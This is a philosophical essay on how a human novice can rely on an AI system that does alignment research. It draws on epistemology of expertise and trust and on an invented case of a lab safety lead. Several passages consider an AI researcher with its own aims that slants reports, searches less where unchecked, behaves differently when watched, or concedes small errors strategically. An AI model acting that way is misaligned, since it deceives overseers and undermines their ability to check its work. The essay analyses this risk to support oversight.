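# Trusting AI researchers whose work one cannot check

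## The novice, the expert and the AI researcher

In the theory of knowledge, the novice/expert problem is the question of how someone who knows little about a field can decide whose word to take on it. Patients face it with doctors, and jurors with forensic witnesses. A novice is anyone who cannot judge a field's questions from her own knowledge, so even a surgeon is a novice about bridges. Philosophers have discussed the problem since Plato, and courts, economists and professional bodies have worked out practical answers.

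AI developers have recently run into this problem in a new form. They now use AI researchers, meaning AI systems (not people who study AI) that carry out research and report conclusions. Some of that research concerns alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend. Alignment also means the result of that work, so an aligned system is one that pursues those things. The person who has to decide whether to act on the findings may be unable to follow the reasoning behind them.

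### Is reliance on experts blind?

In Plato's early dialogue *Charmides*, Socrates asks whether a man can examine someone who claims to know something and find out whether he does. His example is whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. In *Experts*, which later writers still argue with, Goldman (2001) points out that Plato's word *techne*, often translated as "knowledge", might be better translated as "expertise".

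John Hardwig argued in two papers, published in 1985 and 1991, that a layperson who relies on an expert relies blindly, because the layperson does not have the expert's reasons. Goldman accepts that the layperson lacks these reasons and explains how. A novice usually lacks some or all of the expert's premises, is badly placed to judge how strongly they support the conclusion, and does not know most of the possible objections to the argument or the replies to them.

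Hardwig did not conclude that laypeople know nothing about medicine or physics; he held that they can get knowledge from an expert's word. But to call the reliance blind seems to imply that nobody could be rationally justified in it, and Goldman takes that to be scepticism of a sort. (Hardwig wavered a little on the point. In 1991 he first wrote that trust must be "at least partially blind", and then carried on without the qualifier.)

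Goldman replies that a novice who lacks the expert's reasons for a conclusion (R) may have other reasons (R*) for believing that the expert has good ones. For example, a patient who cannot read a scan may know that the radiologist trained for years and gains nothing from finding a tumour. These facts are about the radiologist, not the scan, but they still make it more sensible to believe her. Goldman claims only that novices can have such reasons, not that all of them do or that the reasons are easy to get.

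### The dispute over testimony

This is part of a more general dispute about testimony, the philosophers' word for believing something because somebody said it. Some philosophers think that hearers have a default right to believe what they are told. Tyler Burge (1993) defended an "Acceptance Principle": a person may accept as true whatever someone presents as true and she can understand, unless she has stronger reasons not to. He held that this right does not rest on experience. Richard Foley (1994) argued similarly that it is reasonable to let other people's opinions influence us even when we have no special information that they are reliable. Reductionists, by contrast, want the hearer to have evidence that speakers are reliable. The usual objection is that nobody, child or adult, has observed enough to support such a broad generalisation. Goldman is not convinced. He points out that a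 small child mostly hears people talk about things she can see them looking at, such as the cat, and that this may be decent evidence that speakers tend to know what they are talking about. He doesn't press the point, and he doesn't need it to explain how to choose between experts.

What a hearer learns about a speaker can override any default right to believe him. If a passer-by announces a sophisticated mathematical proposition, it matters a great deal whether he is a mathematics professor you know or a nine-year-old. Or suppose you are sitting in a parked car with your eyes closed, listening to a man describe the make and colour of each car that passes. If you open your eyes and find that he is wearing a blindfold, you lose whatever right you had to believe him. Default rights also don't help when two putative experts (people or things presented as experts, whether or not they are) contradict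 each other. The hearer has a default right to believe each of them but cannot be entitled to believe both, and neither Burge's principle nor Foley's favours one over the other. To decide between them, she needs evidence about the speakers or about what other people think.

### What makes someone an expert

Goldman distinguishes expertise from a reputation for it, which many people have without being experts. On his definition, an expert in a field holds more true beliefs about it, or fewer false ones, than the vast majority of people. Because someone could meet that condition by being slightly less wrong than a badly misinformed public, the expert must also have a substantial body of true beliefs, though Goldman admits that this threshold is vague. The expert must also have the skills to use this knowledge to reach true answers to new questions. A scholar who knows all the evidence in a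 dispute and everyone's opinion of it, but is mostly wrong about the answer, is an expert only in a weaker sense.

In the later chapter *Experts*, Grundmann objects to defining experts by comparing true and false beliefs. Someone who suspends judgement on nearly everything will have very few false beliefs but is plainly no expert, while real experts form beliefs on thousands of points and so may well hold more false ones than people who never think about the subject. Defining expertise as reliable competence can solve this problem, but in Grundmann's view it can't handle the case of Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but has a close friend, Andrew, a world-famous mathematician who answers all his mathematical questions at once. Max ends up with many true mathematical beliefs, reliably produced, but he is still not a mathematician. Grundmann therefore turns to an account on which experts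 are sufficiently competent because they have more evidence than most people and reason better from it.

Both cases bear on AI researchers, and the definitions apply to a machine whether or not it has beliefs, if we read "beliefs" as "the answers it gives". For a novice who only wants true answers, Max is as good as Andrew as long as Andrew answers the telephone. A system that mostly restates what humans have already found out is in something like Max's position, and it would not be competent on the unanswered questions that research addresses. So Goldman's clause about new questions matters most for AI researchers.

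Grundmann also denies that an expert must understand why she is right. His example is the mathematician Ramanujan, who solved hard problems correctly without having proofs. Grundmann thinks lay mathematicians should have deferred to him because he was so reliable. On this view, an AI researcher could be an expert without being able to explain why its results are right. But somebody would still have had to find out in some other way that Ramanujan's solutions were correct.

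### What a novice can observe

Scientists can judge how good a colleague is by a method that Philip Kitcher (1993), whom Goldman follows on this, calls calibration. A scientist compares the colleague's opinions with her own, or with those of a third scientist whom she has already checked against her own. The novice cannot do this, because she has no opinions in the field, or none that she would rely on. She is more like a juror listening to two eyewitnesses who disagree about a crime. The juror did not see the crime, but he can find out whether each witness was really at the scene and how good their eyesight is.

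Goldman divides an expert's statements into esoteric and exoteric ones. Esoteric statements belong to the expert's field, and a novice cannot tell from her own knowledge whether they are true. Exoteric statements lie outside the field, and she may be able to check them, either when the expert makes them or later. She cannot check some esoteric statements because she does not know the vocabulary. She understands others but still cannot check them. For example, "the fault appeared in none of ten thousand trials" is plain English, but she cannot verify it if she has no way to inspect the trials. Goldman presumes that esoteric statements make up a large part of most expert arguments, so listening to the argument tends to help a novice less than she would hope.

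He lists five sources of evidence that might help her choose between two rival experts:

- the arguments each gives for her own view and against the other's;
- agreement from further putative experts;
- appraisals by people who judge expertise, including formal credentials;
- evidence of the experts' interests and biases on the question;
- their track records.

Goldman does not claim that the list is complete. Each item is, or can supply, a sign of expertise, meaning something a novice can observe that makes it more likely that an adviser is right. He wrote the list with human experts in mind, and an AI system differs from them in ways that could undermine some signs and make others more reliable.

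### What AI researchers do now

Most of what outsiders know about AI researchers comes from the companies that build them. In *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it now had an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out a clearly specified piece of research under human direction, even one that would take a skilled person several days. OpenAI also reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. An agent is an AI system that works through a task in many steps, and a workday is eight hours. The figure measures running time, not the quality of the work.

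By OpenAI's own figures, over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a human four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention, and an AI classifier sorted the successes from the failures. Very little of what the agents produced was high-level planning. OpenAI says people still set the priorities and decide which results to pursue. The company aims to have a full automated researcher by March 2028, and it expects that such a system could also work as an alignment researcher.

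Anthropic, a rival developer, announced on 17 September that its model Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). This too is the company's own rating, and Anthropic rated none of the work as fully autonomous (EconoTimes, 2026, *Claude Rated “Lead” for 26% of Anthropic R&D Work; None Fully Autonomous*).

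The nearest thing to an outside check came on 5 November from METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models and spent about eleven weeks with Anthropic's internal data and staff. METR estimated that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had been growing since October 2025 at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval: 1.5 to 2.8), and it attributed most of the speed-up to AI. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports these figures. It also reports a much larger one that deserves less weight, from informal polls and interviews in which employees with access to the strongest internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. Human researchers remained in control and mostly used the models as assistants. Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*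 reports METR's warning that the benchmark index covers tasks that are easy to verify and so may exaggerate the real improvement.

Readers who try to check METR's reasoning face the novice's difficulty again. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information before publication, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. According to Diario Popular, the evaluators told readers to expect to rely on METR's judgement more than usual. Readers do have some R* to go on. METR was open about the redactions, and NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* notes that METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, although the companies give it access and free use of their models.

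Insiders are also unsure of their own position. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met a threshold in its safety policy concerning AI-assisted research doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. The company said it had based this on what it expected from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models" (quoted in Zinner 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). A day earlier it had judged that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, and called that judgement uncertain. At the end of the month its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI models could not yet build their successors without human intervention but might be able to in the near future (The Straits Times, *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*).

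### An invented example

The following case and its numbers are invented, but the case goes only slightly beyond what the developers describe. A laboratory is preparing its next model. An AI researcher has studied the training method and tells the laboratory's safety lead that it leaves no serious fault in that model. She has to say "go" or "wait". She is good at her job, but she cannot follow the argument, so on this question she is a novice. She starts at a probability of 0.6 that the claim is true. She considers a wrong "go", which would let a seriously faulty model through, 50 times as bad as a needless delay, so 0.6 is far too low for her to say "go".

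Nearly everything the AI researcher has given her is esoteric. She does not understand parts of the argument, and although she understands the conclusion very well, she can't check it before she has to decide. If the researcher is wrong, the fault may not show up until the model is in use.

Goldman's novice chooses between two experts, whereas the safety lead has one adviser, and so far nobody has contradicted it. Burge's principle might then give her a default right to accept the claim, if the principle extends to machines. But that right would not tell her how sure to be, and her decision depends on how sure she is. She also has to consider that the adviser may have aims of its own and that its report may serve them, which patients seldom worry about with a radiologist.

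So she is looking for R*, the facts about the AI researcher that she can observe and that are more likely if its claim is true than if it is false. Any such fact should raise her probability of 0.6, and a fact that is more likely if the claim is false should lower it, though it is hard to say by how much.

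## Deciding whether trust or only reliance is needed

Before the safety lead looks for such facts, she should decide what she wants from the AI researcher. She may only need to rely on its claim being true, as she relies on a thermometer to read correctly, or she may want it to be on her side, which is closer to trust. Philosophers have argued for forty years about how reliance differs from trust.

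### What trust adds to reliance

To rely on something is to act on the expectation that it will perform, regardless of why it does. *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI* (Durán and Pozzi, 2025), a survey of the debate, describes the usual view of trust as reliance plus an "extra factor". Nobody has settled what that factor is.

Pritchard (2026), in *Generative AI is untrustworthy*, uses the example of a tax adviser to show that trust and reliance must differ. The adviser is careless by nature, but his boss regularly audits his work. A client who knows about the audits has good reason to rely on him to get her taxes right, although she does not trust him. Ryan (2020), in *In AI We Trust*, borrows a case from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats the women on his staff decently only because he fears legal penalties. The women can count on decent treatment while the penalties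 last. If he lapses, they will be disappointed but not betrayed, because they never trusted him.

Annette Baier (1986) made this contrast between betrayal and disappointment central to the subject. A friend who lets you down may have betrayed you, while a car that fails to start has only disappointed you. Baier explained the difference by saying that to trust someone is to rely on his goodwill towards you, rather than on his habits, his fears or motives unrelated to you. Karen Jones (1996) added that the truster expects the other person to be moved directly by the thought that she is counting on him. Hatherley (2020), in *Limits of trust in medical AI*, quotes both. The goodwill condition is the claim that trust requires expecting the other party to act out of concern for the truster.

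Russell Hardin (2002) based trust on interests rather than goodwill. On his account, you trust someone when you believe he takes your interests into account because they are yours, so that his own interests "encapsulate" them. Hatherley quotes him as writing, "I would not, in our usual sense, trust a fully programmed automaton". This applied even to one programmed to discover and serve his interests, though he allowed that he might come to rely on it heavily.

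Katherine Hawley (2014, 2019) dropped motives altogether. On her account, to trust someone to do something, you must believe he has a commitment to do it. Her example is John, who brings extra sandwiches to work every day. His colleagues may predict that he will do so tomorrow and plan their lunch around it. But John never committed to feeding anyone, so they have no right to feel betrayed if he brings none. Kelp and Simion (2024) retell the case in *Trustworthy AI* and say that the colleagues are entitled to a predictive expectation, about what John will do, but not to a normative one, about what he owes them. A trustworthy person in Hawley's sense avoids unfulfilled commitments, whatever her motives. This requires care in making promises as well as in keeping them.

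All these accounts concern agents, but *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, by Nguyen, describes a form of trust that people can also have towards objects. To trust in this sense is to stop questioning whether a thing will do its job. A climber who trusts her rope stops worrying about it, and someone who trusts an online calendar goes to the events it lists. The philosopher Giubilini concludes that climbers merely rely on their ropes. A climber may think the rope and a friend's hand equally reliable, but only the friend can betray her. I doubt that the two really disagree, since Giubilini asks which failures count as betrayal and Nguyen asks whether the climber keeps checking. Ordinary speech supports at least Nguyen's use of the word, since people say that they trust Google Maps, or that they don't trust the vacuum robot to clean the flat properly, as Viehoff (2023) observes.

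The safety lead most needs to watch for trust in Nguyen's sense, in which she stops questioning the system. She could come to trust a system this way without attributing any goodwill to it, simply because its last twenty reports gave her no trouble. This can be safe if someone else checks the system, just as a climber can safely forget about her rope if somebody inspects it.

### Ryan's case against trusting AI

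In 2019 an expert group set up by the European Commission proposed that people should be able to trust AI itself as well as the people and organisations around it. Ryan thinks this was a mistake. He lists five components of trust: confidence that the other party will do something, belief that it is competent to do it, vulnerability to what it does, the possibility of betrayal, and a suitable motive. He accepts that AI can satisfy the first three. A passenger can be confident in a competent self-driving car and is vulnerable to it.

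Ryan denies that an AI system can betray anyone. He discusses the philosopher Herman Tavani's example of a robot chauffeur that refuses to drive through a red light although Tavani's wife urgently needs to get to hospital. Tavani would feel let down, but he concedes that it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betrayal, because its program left it no choice. Ryan says that designers may program a system to have "motivational states", but that it feels nothing and so cannot care that somebody is counting on it. That rules out trust as Baier and Jones understand it. Other accounts require that the trusted party can take responsibility for what it does, and Ryan argues that responsibility for a machine's errors belongs with the people who build and use it. The remaining "rational" account treats trust as a prediction from past behaviour, which he considers just reliance.

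*Healthy distrust in AI systems* (Paaßen, Alpsancar and colleagues, 2025) reports that critics of this sort sometimes call talk of trusting machines a category mistake. They mean that it is a mistake about what kind of thing a machine is, which better engineering would not remove. Ryan's argument has this form, but he also worries that if people call a system trustworthy, its makers can pass the blame to it. He would find it absurd for a car manufacturer to shrug off a crash because the car had made its own decision. Likewise, in the invented laboratory, if the safety lead says "go" on the AI researcher's word and the new model turns out to be seriously faulty, she and the laboratory will have to answer for it.

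Ryan's paper covers only narrow AI, meaning systems built for specific tasks, because in 2020 he regarded anything more general as speculative. An AI researcher that works on a problem for days does not fit that description well. Ryan's point about feeling does not depend on how narrow the system is. But it is harder to excuse a system on the grounds that its program left it no choice when its own developers did not foresee its behaviour, and Ryan notes that AI systems often surprise their creators.

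Hatherley reaches the same conclusion from a stronger claim. He holds that AI systems "lack motivation entirely", so trusting one is like trusting the sun to rise.

### Trustworthiness without a psychology

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, think that theories like these require a trustee to be too much like a human. People want to know whether a self-driving car is trustworthy, and the question has an answer whether or not the car has a will. Simion and Kelp quote Simon Blackburn's remark that we often trust people without knowing much about their psychology, so long as they have what it takes to do the job.

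Hawley's account seems easier to extend to machines, since it bases trustworthiness on commitments rather than motives. A machine does not promise anything, but perhaps its designers' plan could count as its commitment. Simion and Kelp reply with the example of a cancer-detecting AI whose designers left out the simplest and most common tumours. It works as planned, so it would count as just as trustworthy as a system that finds those tumours. They also object that on Hawley's account one can be trustworthy by avoiding commitments, so a self-driving car could be trustworthy by never agreeing to take anyone anywhere.

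They propose that something is trustworthy at a task to the extent that it is disposed to meet its obligations in that task. A machine gets its obligations from its functions. Its design function is what its designers intend it to do. It may also have an etiological function, which is something earlier machines of its type did that benefited people and so helps to explain why people kept making them. Similarly, the heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood kept our ancestors alive. Where the two functions conflict, the etiological one prevails. So the AI that misses common tumours falls short of its obligations, even though it does what its designers planned, because people have such systems in order to find tumours.

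Kelp and Simion replied to objections from several philosophers in the 2025 volume of the *Asian Journal of Philosophy*. Fei Song defends the goodwill account. She sees no serious problem with saying that present AI is reliable but not trustworthy, since the account allows for a future AI that has goodwill. She also thinks that if present AI could be trustworthy, it could betray us, which seems wrong. Kelp and Simion answer that this is less odd than it sounds. If the sandwich case shows that betrayal is the failure of a normative expectation, then a machine with obligations can betray. And if trust requires that the trusted thing could betray us, and machines cannot, then everyone who claims to trust their car is confused. They also doubt that trust needs a risk of betrayal, because people claim to trust a God who, if he is perfectly good and all-powerful, could never betray them.

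The appeal to how people talk about cars is the weaker part of this reply, because a defender of the goodwill account can say that "trust" has two senses. *Keep Trusting* says roughly this, treating trust in AI systems and trust between persons as distinct notions with a common core. Kelp and Simion have a better, practical argument. AI systems now diagnose certain cancers much better than doctors do, and patients may refuse to rely on a system that philosophers have told them they cannot trust. But this shows why it would be useful to count such systems as trustworthy, and is not evidence that they are.

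Song proposes that we can trust a network of people and machines if the people have goodwill and are trustworthy and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion object that such a network can still treat some groups unjustly even when every part works as it should. The safety lead also has a problem using Song's test. She may know and rightly trust the colleagues who built the AI researcher, but the network passes only if the AI researcher is reliable, which is what she is trying to find out. The builders' goodwill doesn't automatically carry over into what they build, which is why alignment research is needed.

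Dong-yong Choi objects that having a function does not oblige a thing to fulfil it. Kelp and Simion agree, and say that a function only fixes what ought to happen when the thing works normally in normal conditions. A satellite navigator that nobody installs therefore breaks no obligation by failing to guide anyone. The reference to normal conditions helps with Choi's objection but is hard to apply to an AI researcher, because it is unclear what the normal conditions are for work on questions nobody has answered. Paaßen and colleagues think it appropriate to trust a system with the tasks it was trained for while distrusting it beyond them. Making claims about a model that nobody has built yet may well fall outside those tasks.

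J. Adam Carter raises the most troubling objection to Kelp and Simion's theory. If only representational functions, which are functions of saying how things are, create obligations, then the theory cannot classify systems that write code or recommend videos. If every function creates obligations, a recommender that keeps people watching by feeding them conspiracy theories could be perfectly trustworthy. Rune Nyrup raises the same problem and proposes deriving an AI system's obligations from the norms that should govern the social practice in which it plays a part. Kelp and Simion accept the result that Carter finds absurd. They hold that the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching, just as a man who promptly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member. On their view, moral norms govern how we should use the recommender, and whether we should use it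 at all, but don't make it any less trustworthy. They reply to Nyrup that factory machines have also taken over human roles, and nobody thinks morality binds the machines.

Simion and Kelp's answer is consistent, but it means that the safety lead learns little from the word "trustworthy" until somebody adds at what. Her laboratory intends the AI researcher to find out what is true about training methods, but earlier systems of its kind may have stayed in use because people liked their reports. If so, a system could be very good at what kept its predecessors in use and still mislead her. They could fairly reply that, in their theory, only real benefits give a machine an etiological function. But when nobody can check the reports, a report that helps and one that only seems to help look the same.

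### Reliable but not safe

Pritchard argues that generative AI, which produces text or images after training on very large bodies of human work, fails both as a person and as an object of trust. To show that it fails as a person, he requires only that a trustworthy informant tell you what she believes, a much weaker condition than goodwill. He borrows Jennifer Lackey's example of a creationist who teaches evolution well because that is her job. Her pupils can and should rely on her lessons. But a pupil who gave up his own creationism because of her would surely feel betrayed when he learned that she had never believed what she taught. Pritchard thinks that generative AI imitates human reasoning without understanding the language it produces, although he notes that some researchers disagree. If it understands nothing, then it believes nothing, which makes it more like an instrument such as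 a thermometer than a person who lies.

For trust in objects, he relies on a technical sense of "safe", meaning that an outcome could not easily have failed to happen. He imagines a parachute that opens 99% of the time but has a design flaw that makes it nearly fail whenever anyone pulls the cord. It is reliable but not safe, and he thinks nobody should trust it. A car that only just starts every morning is untrustworthy for the same reason. He says knowledge also requires safety. Someone who concludes from the long odds that her lottery ticket has lost is almost certainly right, but she does not know it until she sees the result in a respected newspaper. She would have been wrong if a few balls had fallen differently, whereas a careful newspaper would not easily print the wrong numbers.

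On his view, generative AI is like the flawed parachute. It is usually right but sometimes makes things up, including sources that don't exist. When a user points out an error, it usually retracts the claim at once. He takes this to show that it was never much concerned with accuracy, rather than confused or lying. He also argues that such systems don't see pictures as we do, because a change in the pixels that no human eye can detect may turn a system's correct description of a picture into nonsense.

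The distinction may not matter to someone who has to decide. If a wrong "go" is 50 times as bad as a needless delay, the safety lead should say "go" only if the probability that the claim is true is above 50/51, or about 0.98. A parachute with a 99% chance of opening passes that test. If 0.99 really is the chance on this jump, how narrowly the parachute opens doesn't affect her expected loss. Pritchard says skydivers carry a reserve parachute to make failure remote. But a reserve also raises the probability of landing alive, so the example does not show that we care about safety as well as probability. The lottery example separates the two more clearly, but it shows only that safety matters for knowledge, and the safety lead can act sensibly without knowledge if the odds are good enough.

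I think his parachute matters to her for a different reason. The 99% figure comes from past jumps. If the parachute nearly failed on every one of them, a colder day or a slightly different way of folding it could make it fail, and the figure is little evidence of how it will perform in those conditions. The AI researcher's record also comes from past questions, while its claim is about the next model. If small changes in how someone asks a question often change its answer, she should be wary of applying even a very good record to the new claim.

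Pritchard's argument that these systems don't lie is weaker. He asks why a system bent on deception would give in when challenged. But a clever deceiver caught on a small point might well concede it to stay credible on a larger one. Pritchard's evidence is also mostly about systems that answer questions, whereas an AI researcher that runs experiments can base its claims on the results rather than on fluency alone. He leaves open whether later kinds of AI might be trustworthy, though he doubts it for agents, because developers generally build them as extensions of generative AI. He accepts that people can gain knowledge with the help of generative AI if they have independent support for what it tells them. This is good advice for people who can check, but the safety lead can check only part of the report.

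### Carroll's case for merely reliable machines

Nicholas George Carroll argues in *Philosophy & Technology* that a trustworthy machine may be possible but that nobody should build one. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a software vendor's summary of the article, outlines his argument. Carroll finds three possible readings of Baier's goodwill: the absence of ill will, friendly feeling, or a readiness to treat the fact that someone depends on you as a reason to act. In his view no current system satisfies any of them, since even the weakest requires a system that could act out of ill will but does not. A future system might satisfy them, but even people who have these dispositions sometimes fail to show them. If an artificial nanny with real affection for a child one day failed to show it, that would be a betrayal, whereas a bookshelf that drops its books has only malfunctioned. Since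 we can choose what to build, Carroll says, we should build things like the bookshelf, which can only malfunction.

The bookshelf is a good model if a machine must either care about us or have no motives. But a system could also have aims that include no concern for us. On Baier's account, it could not betray anyone who expected no goodwill from it, but it would not fail like a bookshelf either. A loose shelf drops books regardless of who is underneath, whereas a system with aims might make errors where they serve those aims, and make the fewest where someone is looking. So Carroll's advice is sound only if developers can make sure that what they build has no such aims. It is much less clear that they can do this than that a carpenter can, because they train these systems instead of writing out their behaviour line by line.

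### How far an audit reaches

The tax adviser's client can rely on him without needing his goodwill. His boss's audits help her because they catch mistakes, which are then corrected, and because he takes more care when he knows his work may be checked. Schneier (2025), in *AI and Trust*, thinks whole societies work like this. He distinguishes trust between persons, which rests on morals and reputation, from social trust, which rests on laws and on security technologies that "force us to act trustworthy". People get into cars driven by strangers because of such laws and technologies. Schneier argues that social trust is the kind that matters for AI, and that companies will profit from our tendency to confuse it with personal trust.

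Suppose that the boss checks the adviser's arithmetic but never asks whether he overlooked a deduction. The audit then gives the client no reason to believe that he looked for every deduction. For that she is relying on his motives, which may be pride, habit, fondness for her or the wish to get home early. She would want to know if he earned a commission on something he had recommended to her. The deterrent also covers only work that he thinks the boss might examine and could judge. If he learns which files nobody opens, he can put less effort into them.

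Whatever the word "trust" means, goodwill is therefore useful in practice, because it still motivates someone to act in the client's interest when nobody is checking. But other motives do this too, and goodwill may not be the best one for an adviser. A scientist who dislikes you may still tell you the truth about your experiment because she cannot bear to get things wrong, while a kind doctor may hide a bad prognosis out of concern for the patient. Even if trust requires goodwill, then, goodwill may be the wrong thing to look for in someone whose job is to report findings.

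In the invented laboratory, colleagues can rerun the AI researcher's code and confirm its figures. They will find it harder to tell whether it ran the tests most likely to expose a fault, stopped looking once the results were favourable, or left out a doubt that would have changed the safety lead's mind. They also cannot check an argument that none of them can follow. On all these points, the safety lead is relying on the system's motives, if it has any.

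A certificate does not settle the matter either. Paaßen and colleagues imagine an insurer that sets premiums using a system that estimates people's risk of illness and has passed every independent test. A customer could still reasonably distrust the system, because the insurer gains if the estimates are too high, an attitude Paaßen and colleagues call "healthy distrust". With an AI researcher, the conflicting interest might be the system's own rather than a company's.

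### Aims without goodwill

Someone can consistently deny that an AI system has goodwill and still worry that it has aims of its own, depending on why she denies the goodwill. Hatherley's reason is that AI has no motivation of any kind. Anyone who accepts that should not fear its aims. She can still worry about its errors, but not about errors that serve a purpose. Ryan's reason is that AI feels nothing, and a system without feelings can still have aims in the thin sense that it adjusts its behaviour, as circumstances change, so as to bring about some outcome. A chess program, for example, feels nothing about winning but responds to every change on the board with a move that brings a win closer.

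Pritchard doubts that generative AI has the psychology that deceit requires, though he acknowledges that many writers use "deception" in a sense that involves no intention. The safety lead doesn't need to settle this, because if the AI researcher's reports regularly lean towards an outcome she would not choose, she will make the same mistakes whether or not anything in the system counts as an intention. Deciding whether present systems have aims even in the thin sense requires evidence, since it doesn't follow from the definition of trust.

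If a machine can have aims in a thin sense, because of what it does, it would be inconsistent to deny it goodwill because it lacks feelings. Carroll's readings of goodwill suggest what one might look for. Absence of ill will would mean that the system does not slant its report against her interests, even when this would serve some other aim. Responsiveness to her dependence would mean that it searches harder for faults when it learns that a release depends on the answer, and that it mentions doubts she did not think to ask about. In Pritchard's human example, a car salesman sees that a customer has badly misunderstood the condition of a car and keeps quiet. He has not lied, but he has still let the customer down. Friendly feeling adds nothing beyond these behaviours that the person relying on the system could observe, so she can leave it out.

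So she would want to see the AI researcher report results that count against its own earlier conclusions, correct misunderstandings that work in its favour, and behave the same way whether or not it has reason to think anyone will check. The last of these is the strongest evidence but the hardest to observe, because the system might recognise when she is watching. A strategic adviser, one that chooses what to say by its effect on the listener in order to serve its own aims, would also volunteer doubts and admit mistakes for as long as this made her more likely to believe it. If a well-disposed adviser and a strategic one would show these signs equally often, seeing them doesn't help her tell which she has. People have the same problem with each other, and they usually learn whether a friend has goodwill from occasions when the friend had to give something up to act on it. It therefore matters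 what, if anything, an AI researcher could lose by telling the truth.

### What the safety lead has to ask for

The safety lead's decision requires only reliance. She has to raise her probability from 0.6 to above 0.98 or else say "wait", and that calculation doesn't depend on whether she feels trust or whether the AI researcher could betray her. Ferrario (2025) found it "somewhat disheartening" that the debate about reliance and trust in AI was still going on, but the safety lead can decide without resolving it.

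But the claim has two parts, which she has to judge separately. Her colleagues can check whether the experiments gave the reported results, so for that part she relies on them, and she can trust them in the full sense and hold them to their word. The claim that the training method leaves no serious fault also depends on how well the AI researcher searched and whether it told her everything it found. For that part she needs evidence of both its competence and its aims, because neither can replace the other. A brilliant adviser whose aims differ from hers can mislead her more effectively than a mediocre one. And an AI researcher that aimed only to tell her the truth would still be of little use if no human or machine could yet tell which training methods leave faults.

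## Checking whether the field can produce experts

Before the safety lead looks for evidence of the AI researcher's competence, she should ask whether its field can have experts yet. Astrologers study for years and rank one another, but their rankings don't help a novice find someone who can predict the future, because nobody can read it in the stars.

### Regularity and feedback

*Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009), by the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, gives two conditions for skilled intuition. The environment must contain cues that reliably indicate what will happen next, and the professional must have had the chance to learn those cues through long practice and quick, unambiguous feedback. Kahneman and Klein had expected to disagree about when to trust professional intuition. Kahneman had spent much of his career showing how intuitive judgement goes wrong, while Klein had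 studied fire commanders, who usually thought of a single plan, ran through it in their heads and acted on it successfully.

Nurses who care for very ill newborn babies can meet both conditions. Some could detect a dangerous infection before the blood tests turned positive, though at first they could not say how. Researchers who questioned them about particular cases found a set of cues, some new to the medical literature. A trader who picks shares has plenty of practice and feedback but no regularity to learn. If public information predicted a share's price, the price would already reflect it.

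People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the case of an early twentieth-century physician who often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. He checked by feeling their tongues and did not wash his hands between patients, so he infected them and his predictions came true.

An AI researcher offers arguments and data rather than hunches, but it still has to judge which experiments to run and what the results mean. Larrick and Feiler write in *Expertise in Decision Making* that people who develop expertise through experience and training need immediate and accurate feedback, which experience can supply only if the task is predictable.

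*Competence in experts* (Shanteau, 1992) uses differences between tasks to explain why two groups of psychologists reached opposite conclusions about experts. Those who studied decisions had mostly looked at people who judge behaviour, such as clinical psychologists. Those who studied thinking had mostly looked at fields with stable subject matter, such as physics. In Shanteau's review, astronomers, livestock judges, test pilots, chess masters, mathematicians and accountants performed well, while stockbrokers, psychiatrists, court judges, personnel selectors and intelligence analysts performed badly. The successful groups tended to have predictable problems, repeated tasks and good feedback.

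Nurses, physicians and auditors appeared on both lists. An auditor may judge unpaid invoices well and signs of fraud badly. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think most expertise is like this. They add that neither the professional nor an onlooker can easily see where the skill ends, and that the professional's confidence is a poor guide.

An AI researcher's skills are likely to be uneven in the same way. It can practise programming and mathematics far more than any human could, because tests and proof checkers show almost at once whether an attempt succeeded. But practice without feedback doesn't produce skill in a machine either. A safety lead who has seen it write excellent code may assume it is equally good at predicting faults in a model nobody has built.

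### Tetlock's forecasters

The best-known study of a field with doubtful experts is Philip Tetlock's, published as a book in 2005. *Forecasting tournaments* (2014) reports that he collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts. Jason Collins describes the design in his review of the book, *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*. The project ran for almost twenty years, and the experts typically had a doctorate and averaged 12 years of experience. For each question, they divided ten points among three outcomes, such as a government losing power, keeping it or strengthening its position.

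Tetlock scored experts' forecasts on calibration, which is high if things they called 10% likely happened about 10% of the time, and on discrimination, which is high if they gave high probabilities to what happened and low ones to what didn't. The experts barely beat a rule that gave every outcome one chance in three, and they did no better in their own field than outside it. They beat Berkeley undergraduates, who did terribly, but lost to a rule that predicted the recent past would continue, and lost by much more to statistical models.

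The experts Tetlock called foxes, who drew on many ideas and doubted grand theories, did best. When events surprised them, they changed their minds by about 59% as much as probability theory required. Hedgehogs, who applied one big idea to everything, changed theirs by 19%.

The economist Bryan Caplan partly defends the experts. He argues that the questions were hard and offered only sensible answers, so nobody could choose a million per cent growth. This makes the rule of giving every answer equal odds look better than it is. But it doesn't explain why the experts lost to such simple rules.

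Kahneman and Klein conclude that long-term political forecasting is impossible because history is too complex. That seems too strong, since the statistical models must have used some regularity to do so much better. Kahneman and Klein accept elsewhere that algorithms can use weak regularities that people miss or apply inconsistently. They cite a review of 136 studies, mostly from psychology and medicine, in which mechanical prediction beat human judgement in 63, roughly tied in 65 and lost in 8.

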